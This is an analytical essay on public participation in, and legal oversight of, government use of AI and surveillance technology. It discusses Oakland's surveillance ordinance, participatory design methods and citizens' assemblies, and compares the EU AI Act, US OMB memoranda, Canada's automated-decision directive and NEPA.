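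The commission cannot block a proposal. Staff can still go to the council if the commission objects, and can go without its recommendation if it misses the 90-day deadline. The council must consider the commission's advice before approving a technology. It has strong power to block one because, according to the EFF, a digital rights group, it may approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal protects privacy and civil rights, and no alternative would achieve the goal for less money or with less harm to civil liberties.

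Oakland's ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. Police must believe in good faith that they need the technology because somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, or because evidence about such a danger may be destroyed. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, but it lets the police define an emergency, and the council can approve their use of the exception in a closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope", because repeated extensions could cancel out the rule. Oakland's definition is narrower, though it still depends on what the police believe.

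Oakland has also had trouble with compliance. The nine commissioners had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. In 2021 the group Secure Justice went to court, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission can't give useful advice if staff can withhold the facts, whatever the law says about considering that advice.

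### Do records filter out demands to stop?

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped Oakland partly escape the legibility trap. The power to refuse was in the law before any particular proposal arrived, the reviewing body was outside the police department, the agency had to justify its proposal, and it had to report every year. They credit residents who organized and gained legal authority. The list is plausible, but three cases can't show which conditions mattered. Pandey and Saxena say they chose the cases to show the same process in different settings, not to represent American cities. That is a fair way to illustrate a theory, but it doesn't show how common the process is.

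To show that an official record left out a demand, a researcher needs both the record and independent evidence that somebody made the demand. The method called for one community-produced document per case, but the list has none for Allegheny County. The objection about poverty comes from research published about three years after the model's introduction, and Pandey and Saxena do not show that anybody raised it at the county's meetings. If the county didn't invite the families, it excluded their objection when it chose the participants, before anybody took notes.

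The main evidence about Detroit's 2020 debate is a report by WDET, a local radio station. It shows what people said but not what the council's minutes left out. Council members had heard opponents at several hearings, so they almost certainly knew about the demand to stop using facial recognition. Better minutes would not have helped the opponents, who needed more votes.

Oakland's ordinance also counts against the theory. The 2021 amendments prohibited the city from using facial recognition, other biometric surveillance, and software that predicts crime. The ordinance's introduction mentions the concerns of civil liberties groups. This is hard to reconcile with Pandey and Saxena's conclusion that no official record they examined contains demands for non-deployment.

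Pandey and Saxena interpret Oakland's compliance disputes as the trap moving to a new place. That makes their theory hard to refute, because ignoring residents and obeying them imperfectly both count as support for it. Wolfinger made a similar complaint about nondecisions. Pandey and Saxena do say they would be proved wrong if a well-designed participatory method gave a community real control over a public AI system without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. But such a case would test whether participants need legal power, not whether they lose because of record-keeping.

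The argument about legal power is the more convincing part of the study. Allegheny County could listen to people without having to act on what they said, while Oakland's council had to meet a legal test. Pandey and Saxena also recommend that agencies publish the demands they receive not to deploy a system. This would be useful even if their theory is wrong, because researchers need such records to identify nondecisions.

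Finally, they claim that repeatedly asking people to speak and then failing to respond harms those people's ability to act politically. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of Petty's statement that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of organizing. But the claim resembles what Gaventa found in the Appalachian valley, where repeated defeats discouraged people from trying again.

### What surveillance ordinances have changed

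Other places have adopted similar laws. These usually require an impact report, a policy on use, approval by elected officials and annual reports, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out* from NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers. The American Civil Liberties Union promotes a standard text for cities to adopt, and at least 25 jurisdictions had passed some version by 2021. ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) calls for public input on "if and how" a city should acquire surveillance technology.

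It is harder to find out how often these laws stop or change a purchase. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven of 14 localities and none in four. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, all in California, had required changes to policies on how police could use a technology. The four inactive places were mostly small and may have had little to review. Fidler does not count rejected proposals, and nobody seems to have published a count across cities since. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, thought early compliance was giving the public more information and cities more control. Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*, which summarizes their findings, adds that in many places it was too early to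 know whether the laws had a meaningful effect.

The number of proposals a council rejects could be a misleading measure of an ordinance's effect. Suppose a police department has ten ideas for new technology, drops three because it expects the commission to object, and changes four others to satisfy the commission. If the council then approves all seven remaining proposals, the rejection rate is zero, although the ordinance led the department to drop or change seven of its ten ideas. A low rate could also mean that the council approves whatever the police want. To tell the difference, researchers would need the police's first drafts and the ideas they dropped.

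San Diego's experience shows why approval at the time of purchase may not be enough. The city installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors to save energy and help manage traffic and parking. Cities Today reports that police were later found to have used the footage to investigate crimes. After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras and sensors switched off in September 2020 until the city had an ordinance. General-purpose models raise the same problem. A policy that lists permitted uses, like Oakland's, at least lets residents compare what staff are doing with the list.

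Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech* reports that the police also influenced San Diego's ordinance by obtaining two amendments that community organizers had rejected. One exempted city employees working on behalf of federal agencies, and the other capped lawyers' fees in lawsuits by residents. The cap could make it harder for residents who cannot afford a lawyer to enforce the rules.

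### Starting before there is a product

Review under a surveillance ordinance begins when a department wants a technology. Other methods are meant to involve people before an agency has decided to use AI, or even before it has chosen the problem. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of questions for public agencies deciding whether to go ahead with a proposed AI tool. The researchers developed the questions over eight months with 32 people from four agencies and three advocacy groups. One advocate said agencies can easily postpone public involvement until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created".

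The guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and models, and 24 on how the agency will run the tool. One asks whether the agency and community members want the tool to address different goals. The proposed process has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses topics and decides who should attend.
2. The group discusses a selection of the questions and notes its disagreements.
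3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it.
4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and takes anonymous comments online.

This would help preserve objections that an ordinary project file might omit. But the facilitator has considerable power to set the agenda, and most of the public would comment only after the group had made its recommendation. The process also starts with an AI proposal, so the hypothetical advice charity would still need someone to propose a model for finding unclaimed benefits. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but the paper describes only how the researchers designed it, not whether it changed any agency's decision.

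*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops held in Milwaukee in 2019, where researchers showed a crime-mapping tool to 39 community members, 14 technical experts and seven law enforcement officers. Participants could change the tool's settings and see how the areas it marked as crime hotspots moved. Community members questioned the motivation for the tool, while officers suggested ways to make it fit their work. The researchers had built the tool for the study, so these comments did not change what the police used.

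Haque and colleagues also describe earlier workshops in which social workers and parents who had been through child welfare investigations discussed whether agencies should build predictive models at all. Both groups had serious concerns and wanted to deal with the problems that had led agencies to consider the models. In another study, homeless people, service providers and county workers used comic strips to discuss an AI system for homeless services, and gave useful suggestions about the problem, the data and the model. These studies show that people without technical training can contribute early, but not that agencies will follow their advice.

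*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montréal that trained a model on criteria that came from residents. Over two years, 30 community organizations took part in work on AI-generated pictures of public spaces. The project reduced 634 concepts from the communities to six criteria, and participants compared thousands of pairs of pictures. Mushkani then adjusted an image model to fit their choices. In 2,100 later judgements by residents, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Residents therefore influenced the target, and the model improved by their standards, but they had no preference in more than half of the judgements. In a separate study with 28 residents, discussion reduced disagreement about some ways of judging streets but not others.

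A citizens' assembly lets people with no prior stake in the project consider a larger question. Organizers choose members of the public by lot, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The question they are given largely determines what they can recommend. If a benefits office asked, "How can we use AI to find overpayments fairly?", members might recommend better appeals, but unclaimed benefits would be outside the question. If the office asked, "How should we use AI?", members could consider the charity's idea about unclaimed benefits. If it asked, "What should we improve first?", they could recommend hiring more staff instead of using AI.

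Under the first remit, the office could later tell the public that a randomly chosen group of residents had supported its project. Organizers therefore need to answer the title question of the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Who decides the remit for a deliberative process?* (2026) before they choose the members. The office could ask the charity and some benefit recipients to help write the remit, or let the assembly change it at the first meeting. Whoever chooses the expert witnesses also has influence, because members may not hear about an option that no witness mentions.

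### The case against wide participation

Participation takes time and money. Researchers who spoke to Delgado and colleagues described short deadlines, uncertain funding and managers who wanted projects to serve the organization's own targets. One said participants could not attend every decision because they "have a life to live". These limits are real, but they don't justify spending all the participants' time on the user interface. Paying 30 residents $25 an hour for two eight-hour days would cost $12,000, or 2.4% of the price of the benefits office's $500,000 model. Staff, childcare and meeting rooms would cost extra. The total still seems a reasonable price for advice on whether to buy the model, provided the office is willing to accept a recommendation against it.

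The people who attend may also be unrepresentative. Some project leaders recruited whoever was easy to reach, and one described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". A frontline worker told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies should require all frontline workers to attend, because volunteers would be a "self-selecting group". A city can't require its residents to attend. Choosing residents by lot helps, but can leave out the people most affected. If 2% of residents receive a particular benefit, an assembly of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The organizers could reserve places for recipients, but that would make the assembly less representative of the city as a whole.

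Some critics doubt that residents know enough about AI. Such knowledge matters when a group has to judge whether the data can support a model, as CarCorp's experience showed, but much less when the group is deciding whether to look for overpayments or unclaimed benefits. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that publishing technical details mainly gives power to AI experts from private companies, because ordinary citizens and officials struggle to understand the details. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in terms the public can assess, including who benefits and who bears the burdens. Professional experience can also make people less critical. In Milwaukee, the officers often accepted the first map they saw, while community members and technical experts were more likely to try other settings. Only seven officers took part, so this finding is tentative.

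Delay is a stronger objection when the need is urgent. Oakland addresses this with the emergency exception and the 90-day limit. The limit partly protects staff from a commission that never decides, but it also gives them a reason to wait out the 90 days if the commission lacks the information it needs. Moving quickly can also cause harm. Michigan used a system to detect unemployment fraud for more than two years before the state discovered that over 90% of the system's accusations were false. Earlier consultation would have given people a chance to ask how the state planned to check for errors, though it might not have found them.

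The most serious objection is that participants do not answer to voters. Pandey and Saxena present Detroit opponents of facial recognition as the voice of the community, but some residents may have wanted the police to keep it, as Tate claimed. A well-organized group can dominate a public meeting without representing most people. Oakland handles this fairly well because its commission advises the elected council, which makes the decision. Detroit's council was elected too, but the police did not ask for its approval in 2017.

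## Legal rules compared by the stage they reach

City staff in Oakland have to explain why they need a surveillance technology before they ask for the money to buy it. National rules on AI usually apply later, once an organization has a system in mind.

A law can influence the choice of problem in at least three ways. Legislators could forbid the benefits office from using a model to find overpayments, however well the model works. They could require the office to explain why it wants the model and what else it considered. Or they could give outsiders, such as the advice charity, a right to propose a different purpose and get an answer. A ban leaves the office free to choose any other purpose. A duty to give reasons doesn't by itself block any plan, though officials may drop one they would be embarrassed to defend. If the office has never thought about unclaimed benefits, the right to propose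 is the most direct way to raise them.

### Banned uses and intended purposes in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids some purposes. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring, most systems that infer the emotions of workers or students, and predictions, based solely on profiling, that someone will commit a crime. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

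Most of the act works differently. Legislators listed high-risk uses in fields that include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Whether a system falls on the list depends on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider (usually the vendor) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

If the benefits office were in the EU and a vendor offered it a tool for finding overpayments, the tool would probably be high-risk, because the list covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The vendor would have to manage the tool's risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, all judged against the purpose the vendor wrote down. A tool that found overpayments accurately and fairly would meet these requirements. Nobody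 would have to explain why the vendor had not built a tool for finding unclaimed benefits instead, because the duties depend on a tool's intended purpose and an unbuilt tool has none.

The act reaches the target variable by requiring the vendor's technical file to describe what the system optimizes and what the vendor assumes its data measure. A company that used cost as a proxy for illness would have to record that in the file, which regulators can demand but the public can't.

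The act also covers some changes of purpose. If a city starts using a general writing assistant to judge benefit claims, the city can take on the legal duties of a provider. This puts responsibility on the organization that chose the task, but someone still has to notice when a caseworker starts using the assistant that way.

Public bodies and some private companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it in line with its intended purpose, who may be affected, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. They don't have to consider a different purpose or using no AI. Public authorities must put a summary in an EU database, but police and immigration entries go into a section that the public can't see. The 2024 text does not list skipping this assessment among the breaches that carry fines of up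 to €15 million, so the penalty depends largely on national law.

The duty to make these assessments has not started. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and postponed most of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. That complaint is about how heavy the duties are, which is separate from when they begin, since a law could require much less paperwork and require it earlier.

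### American agencies and the "principal basis" test

US federal agencies follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. Its main duties apply to high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a serious decision. Before deploying AI for such a use, an agency must complete an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the agency's existing processes, and the potential impacts of "using or not using AI". A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

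These rules require an official to compare the model with what staff already do, which the EU's assessment does not. But the comparison covers only one problem, so an agency could compare an overpayments model with human investigators and never mention unclaimed benefits. The memo that M-25-21 replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went slightly further. Under it, an agency that could not quantify a benefit had to show that AI suited the task better than other strategies.

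M-25-21 gives outsiders little power. Agencies must let the public submit feedback "where appropriate". Their AI governance boards consult outside experts as needed, including about new uses. An expert could therefore propose a new use, but the agency picks the experts. The memo creates no rights that the public could enforce. Agencies publish their inventories and summaries of any waivers, but they don't have to publish the assessments.

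Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates", and their role in promoting AI gives them a reason to approve uses that a neutral reviewer might question.

A companion memo on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies from the point at which an agency works out its requirements. This may be too late to affect the choice of problem, because the agency already has AI in mind. Its first tasks are to bring together a team and identify the "reasonably foreseeable use cases" of an AI system. The memo does encourage agencies to specify the result they want and let vendors suggest how to achieve it. It also suggests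 that contracts require vendors to give notice before adding AI features, which would help with the software updates that city officials struggled to control.

According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the General Services Administration has since issued its own AI purchasing rule, which agencies can use before formal rulemaking. The rule incorporates some public comments, but these were on contract terms rather than on what agencies should buy AI for.

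### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Systems at higher levels need more safeguards, and those at the highest need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for government administration.

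Since 2023 the questionnaire has covered the reasons for automating. Departments say what motivated them, such as a backlog, and which client needs the system will meet. They also say whether they considered processes without automation, why they preferred automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system.

These are very good questions for the benefits office. Departments must publish the results, so an advice charity could read and dispute the answers. But a department can admit that it considered no alternatives and still go ahead. Official guidance recommends completing the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. By the start of design, somebody has already proposed automation. A department that breaks the directive may face internal measures under Canada's Financial Administration Act, but the directive gives the charity no right to have its own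 idea considered.

### The rules side by side

The last column of the table covers the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). It reaches the choice of problem more directly than the other three, though it is not an AI law.

| Question | EU AI Act | US memoranda | Canada's directive | NEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the duty begin? | Before sale or use for bans, before first use for rights assessments | When planning a purchase, and again before deployment | Before launch, ideally at the start of design | Before an agency decides on a major project |
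| Must anyone state the problem? | Vendor states the intended purpose | Agency states purpose and benefit | Department states its reasons and clients' needs | Agency states the purpose and need |
| Must they consider alternatives? | No | Existing processes, and not using AI | Asked about non-automated options and not deploying | Yes, including taking no action |
| Who may propose? | No new right | Experts the agency consults | No new right | Public may suggest alternatives |
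| Who defines the purpose? | Vendor, or a user who changes it | Agency, often with a vendor | Department | Agency, often with an applicant |
| Who can block? | Legislators and regulators | Agency officials | Senior officials, or the Treasury Board at the top level | Agency, or a court for a time |
| Is the reasoning public? | Summary for public bodies, with exceptions | Inventory and waivers, not assessments | Yes | Yes |
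| What follows a breach? | Fines or withdrawal, depending on the duty | Agency must stop the use, unless it has a waiver | Internal government measures | Court can send the decision back |

The EU forbids certain purposes, while the American and Canadian rules mainly require reasons for them. None of the three gives outsiders a right to propose a purpose. Such rights exist elsewhere. German works councils, for example, can make proposals about employment, and US purchasing rules have long let companies send agencies unsolicited proposals in the hope of a contract. A vendor with a tool for finding overpayments therefore has a recognized way to suggest that purpose, but the purchasing rules offer no such route to a charity that wants a better service and isn't seeking a contract.

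A proposal for the Council of Europe, an international human rights organization, would have started earlier than the AI laws do. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed that teams begin assessing a project and identifying the people it might affect while planning it. It listed problem formulation among the design tasks and called for involving those people throughout. The framework was a set of methods to help organizations comply with a future treaty, not a law. It would have let the project team decide whom to involve, and it would have applied only after someone had decided to start a project.

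### Do agencies follow the rules?

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the United States. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The inventory was due in January, but agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so a blank might mean that an agency had not finished. It could also mean that the agency had done the work but not reported it.

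Agencies can avoid the assessment by deciding that a use is not high-impact. In more than half of the 32 downgrades Brookings identified between 2024 and 2025, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies upgraded eight uses to high-impact.

The federal personnel office encouraged this reasoning in August 2026. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports its advice that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Under M-25-21, AI used in hiring is presumed to be high-impact, but agencies can decide that a particular use is not. The advice would be reasonable if officials reviewed applicants independently, but the health care audit suggests that they may not. The doctors in that audit could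 choose any patient but mostly followed the algorithm's ranking.

A dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how an agency can miss the duty. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a review in which the agency's inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The SBA was running a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans but had not listed it in its inventory. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact.

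M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. This makes sense for a genuine experiment, since an agency can't assess a system well without trying it. But a pilot can also move the status quo point, as the benefits office's pilot did. In January 2026, the SBA signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, and by July it was expanding its work with the company. If an agency assesses a system only after an expansion like this, refusing the system means giving up something staff already use.

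Bans can also have exceptions that matter more than the ban. The Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. A new version of the policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and noted that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date.

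Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's rules on publishing waivers should still apply to waivers of OMB's own safeguards. They may not cover waivers of prohibitions that the department wrote for itself. This matters in practice because in the same month ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor one million people. ICE said it would check any AI in the contract against the policy.

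The main finding in Canada is that there are few assessments. In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden's team listed about 300 AI tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools did not need one, because they played no part in decisions about people or predated the directive, so the gap does not measure how often departments broke the rules. Assessments can also come too late to influence the choice they explain. Canada's immigration department began testing software to sort visa applications in 2018, before the directive existed, and published its assessment in 2022, when it was extending the system to more countries.

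Nobody seems to have documented a federal project in either country that officials dropped or redefined because of one of these assessments. This is only weak evidence that the duty has no effect, because an official who abandons an idea after trying to fill in the form has little reason to tell anyone. A researcher could compare the first and final versions of Canadian questionnaires to see whether the stated needs or the alternatives changed.

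### What environmental assessment has achieved

Environmental law has a much longer record. Under NEPA, a US agency planning a project with significant environmental effects, such as a dam or a highway, must publish a statement comparing the project with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. Since 2023 the act has also required agencies to invite public comment on alternatives when they begin the statement. Outsiders can therefore propose an alternative before the agency finishes its analysis, which no AI rule in the table guarantees.

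The agency still has a lot of power over the agenda, because it writes the statement of "purpose and need" that alternatives have to meet. *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) concerned a plan to dam a creek to supply water to the city of Marion, Illinois, and a neighbouring water district. The Corps had defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it had not properly studied using two. A federal appeals court ruled that the Corps should have questioned that definition. Under an equivalent ruling on AI, a benefits office might not be allowed to define its purpose as "finding overpayments with machine learning" and then conclude that only machine learning would do.

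Under NEPA, courts can't make an agency choose the better option. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". In 2025 it told judges to defer substantially to agencies' decisions about what their environmental impact statements cover, so a case like *Simmons* may now be harder to win.

Research suggests that such assessments have a real but limited influence. An assessment is more likely to change a road's route than to replace the road with a railway. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Corps and the US Forest Service, found that the law gave environmental specialists inside the agencies more influence, especially when outside groups could back them up with criticism and lawsuits. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues' review of international research, *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (2004),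 concluded that assessments usually had a modest effect on whether projects were approved and how developers designed them.

Taylor's finding is discouraging for M-25-21, which provides an internal reviewer but no published assessment and no right to sue. Canada publishes the assessment but gives readers no special right to challenge it in court.

NEPA is also slow. The White House office that oversaw it found that full environmental statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and Congress has since set a two-year limit for most of them. Part of that time would have gone into designing the projects anyway, but even two years would be far too long for most AI tools, which vendors might replace before the process ended. A benefits office could write a two-page statement of the problem and the options in a few days.

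### Should the law look only at results?

Some people would prefer the law to regulate only what AI systems produce and the harm they do, not their purposes. A regulator could test the overpayments model for false accusations, compare error rates between groups, and order compensation for wrongly accused families. The office would know in advance what it had to achieve and could use whatever method worked. Inventors would not need to persuade an official that a problem deserved attention, which matters because useful ideas often look pointless at first.

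Political control is the more serious worry. Officials with the power to reject a project's purpose could use it because they dislike the people the project would help. Wilkinson reports that Homeland Security's new policy removed or edited earlier language on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. If reviewers had been using that language to decide which projects to approve, a change of government would have changed which problems projects could address. The same power over universities could do lasting damage. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and M-25-21 exempts most basic and applied research, so policymakers seem to have taken some of this concern seriously.

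Rules about outputs also involve politics. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to address a set of principles on bias in their contracts for large language models and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. To apply these principles, someone in government has to decide what counts as a biased answer.

An output test also can't detect a problem that nobody worked on. In the earlier example, 2,000 families were each missing $900 a year, or $1.8 million a year in total. If the overpayments model never makes a mistake, the regulator will find no false accusations, no gap between groups and nobody to compensate, but the families will still be missing that money. They might sue if the law obliged the office to look for them, but their claim would be under benefits law, and the model's outputs would be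 irrelevant to it.

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, offers a way to choose between the two approaches. It argues that regulators should set standards for results when they can measure results easily. When they can't, and organizations differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all, it can work better to make each organization plan and justify its own approach. False accusations fit the first case fairly well, and the choice between aiming a system at overpayments and aiming it at unclaimed benefits fits the second.

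There is some evidence that a duty to plan can change behaviour even without a duty to carry out the plan. In the 1990s, several American states passed laws that made factories study how to reduce toxic chemicals but generally left them free to ignore the results. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared factories in states with and without such laws and estimated that the laws cut toxic releases by nearly 30%. The effect seemed to fade after about six years. Factories may have found savings they had never looked for. A benefits office would save nothing by finding unclaimed benefits, so a similar duty could well have less effect there.

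The case for acting earlier is strongest for public bodies, which spend public money and often serve people who can't go elsewhere. It would be reasonable to make them publish a short statement of the problem before they seek money for a system that affects people's rights or income. They would then accept other proposals for a few weeks and answer the serious ones in writing. Officials would still make the final choice, and private research would be unaffected. Some offices would write the answers after making up their minds, as agencies have done with environmental statements. Even then, the charity would have a dated proposal and a written refusal, which it could take to a newspaper or an auditor, or raise at the next election.
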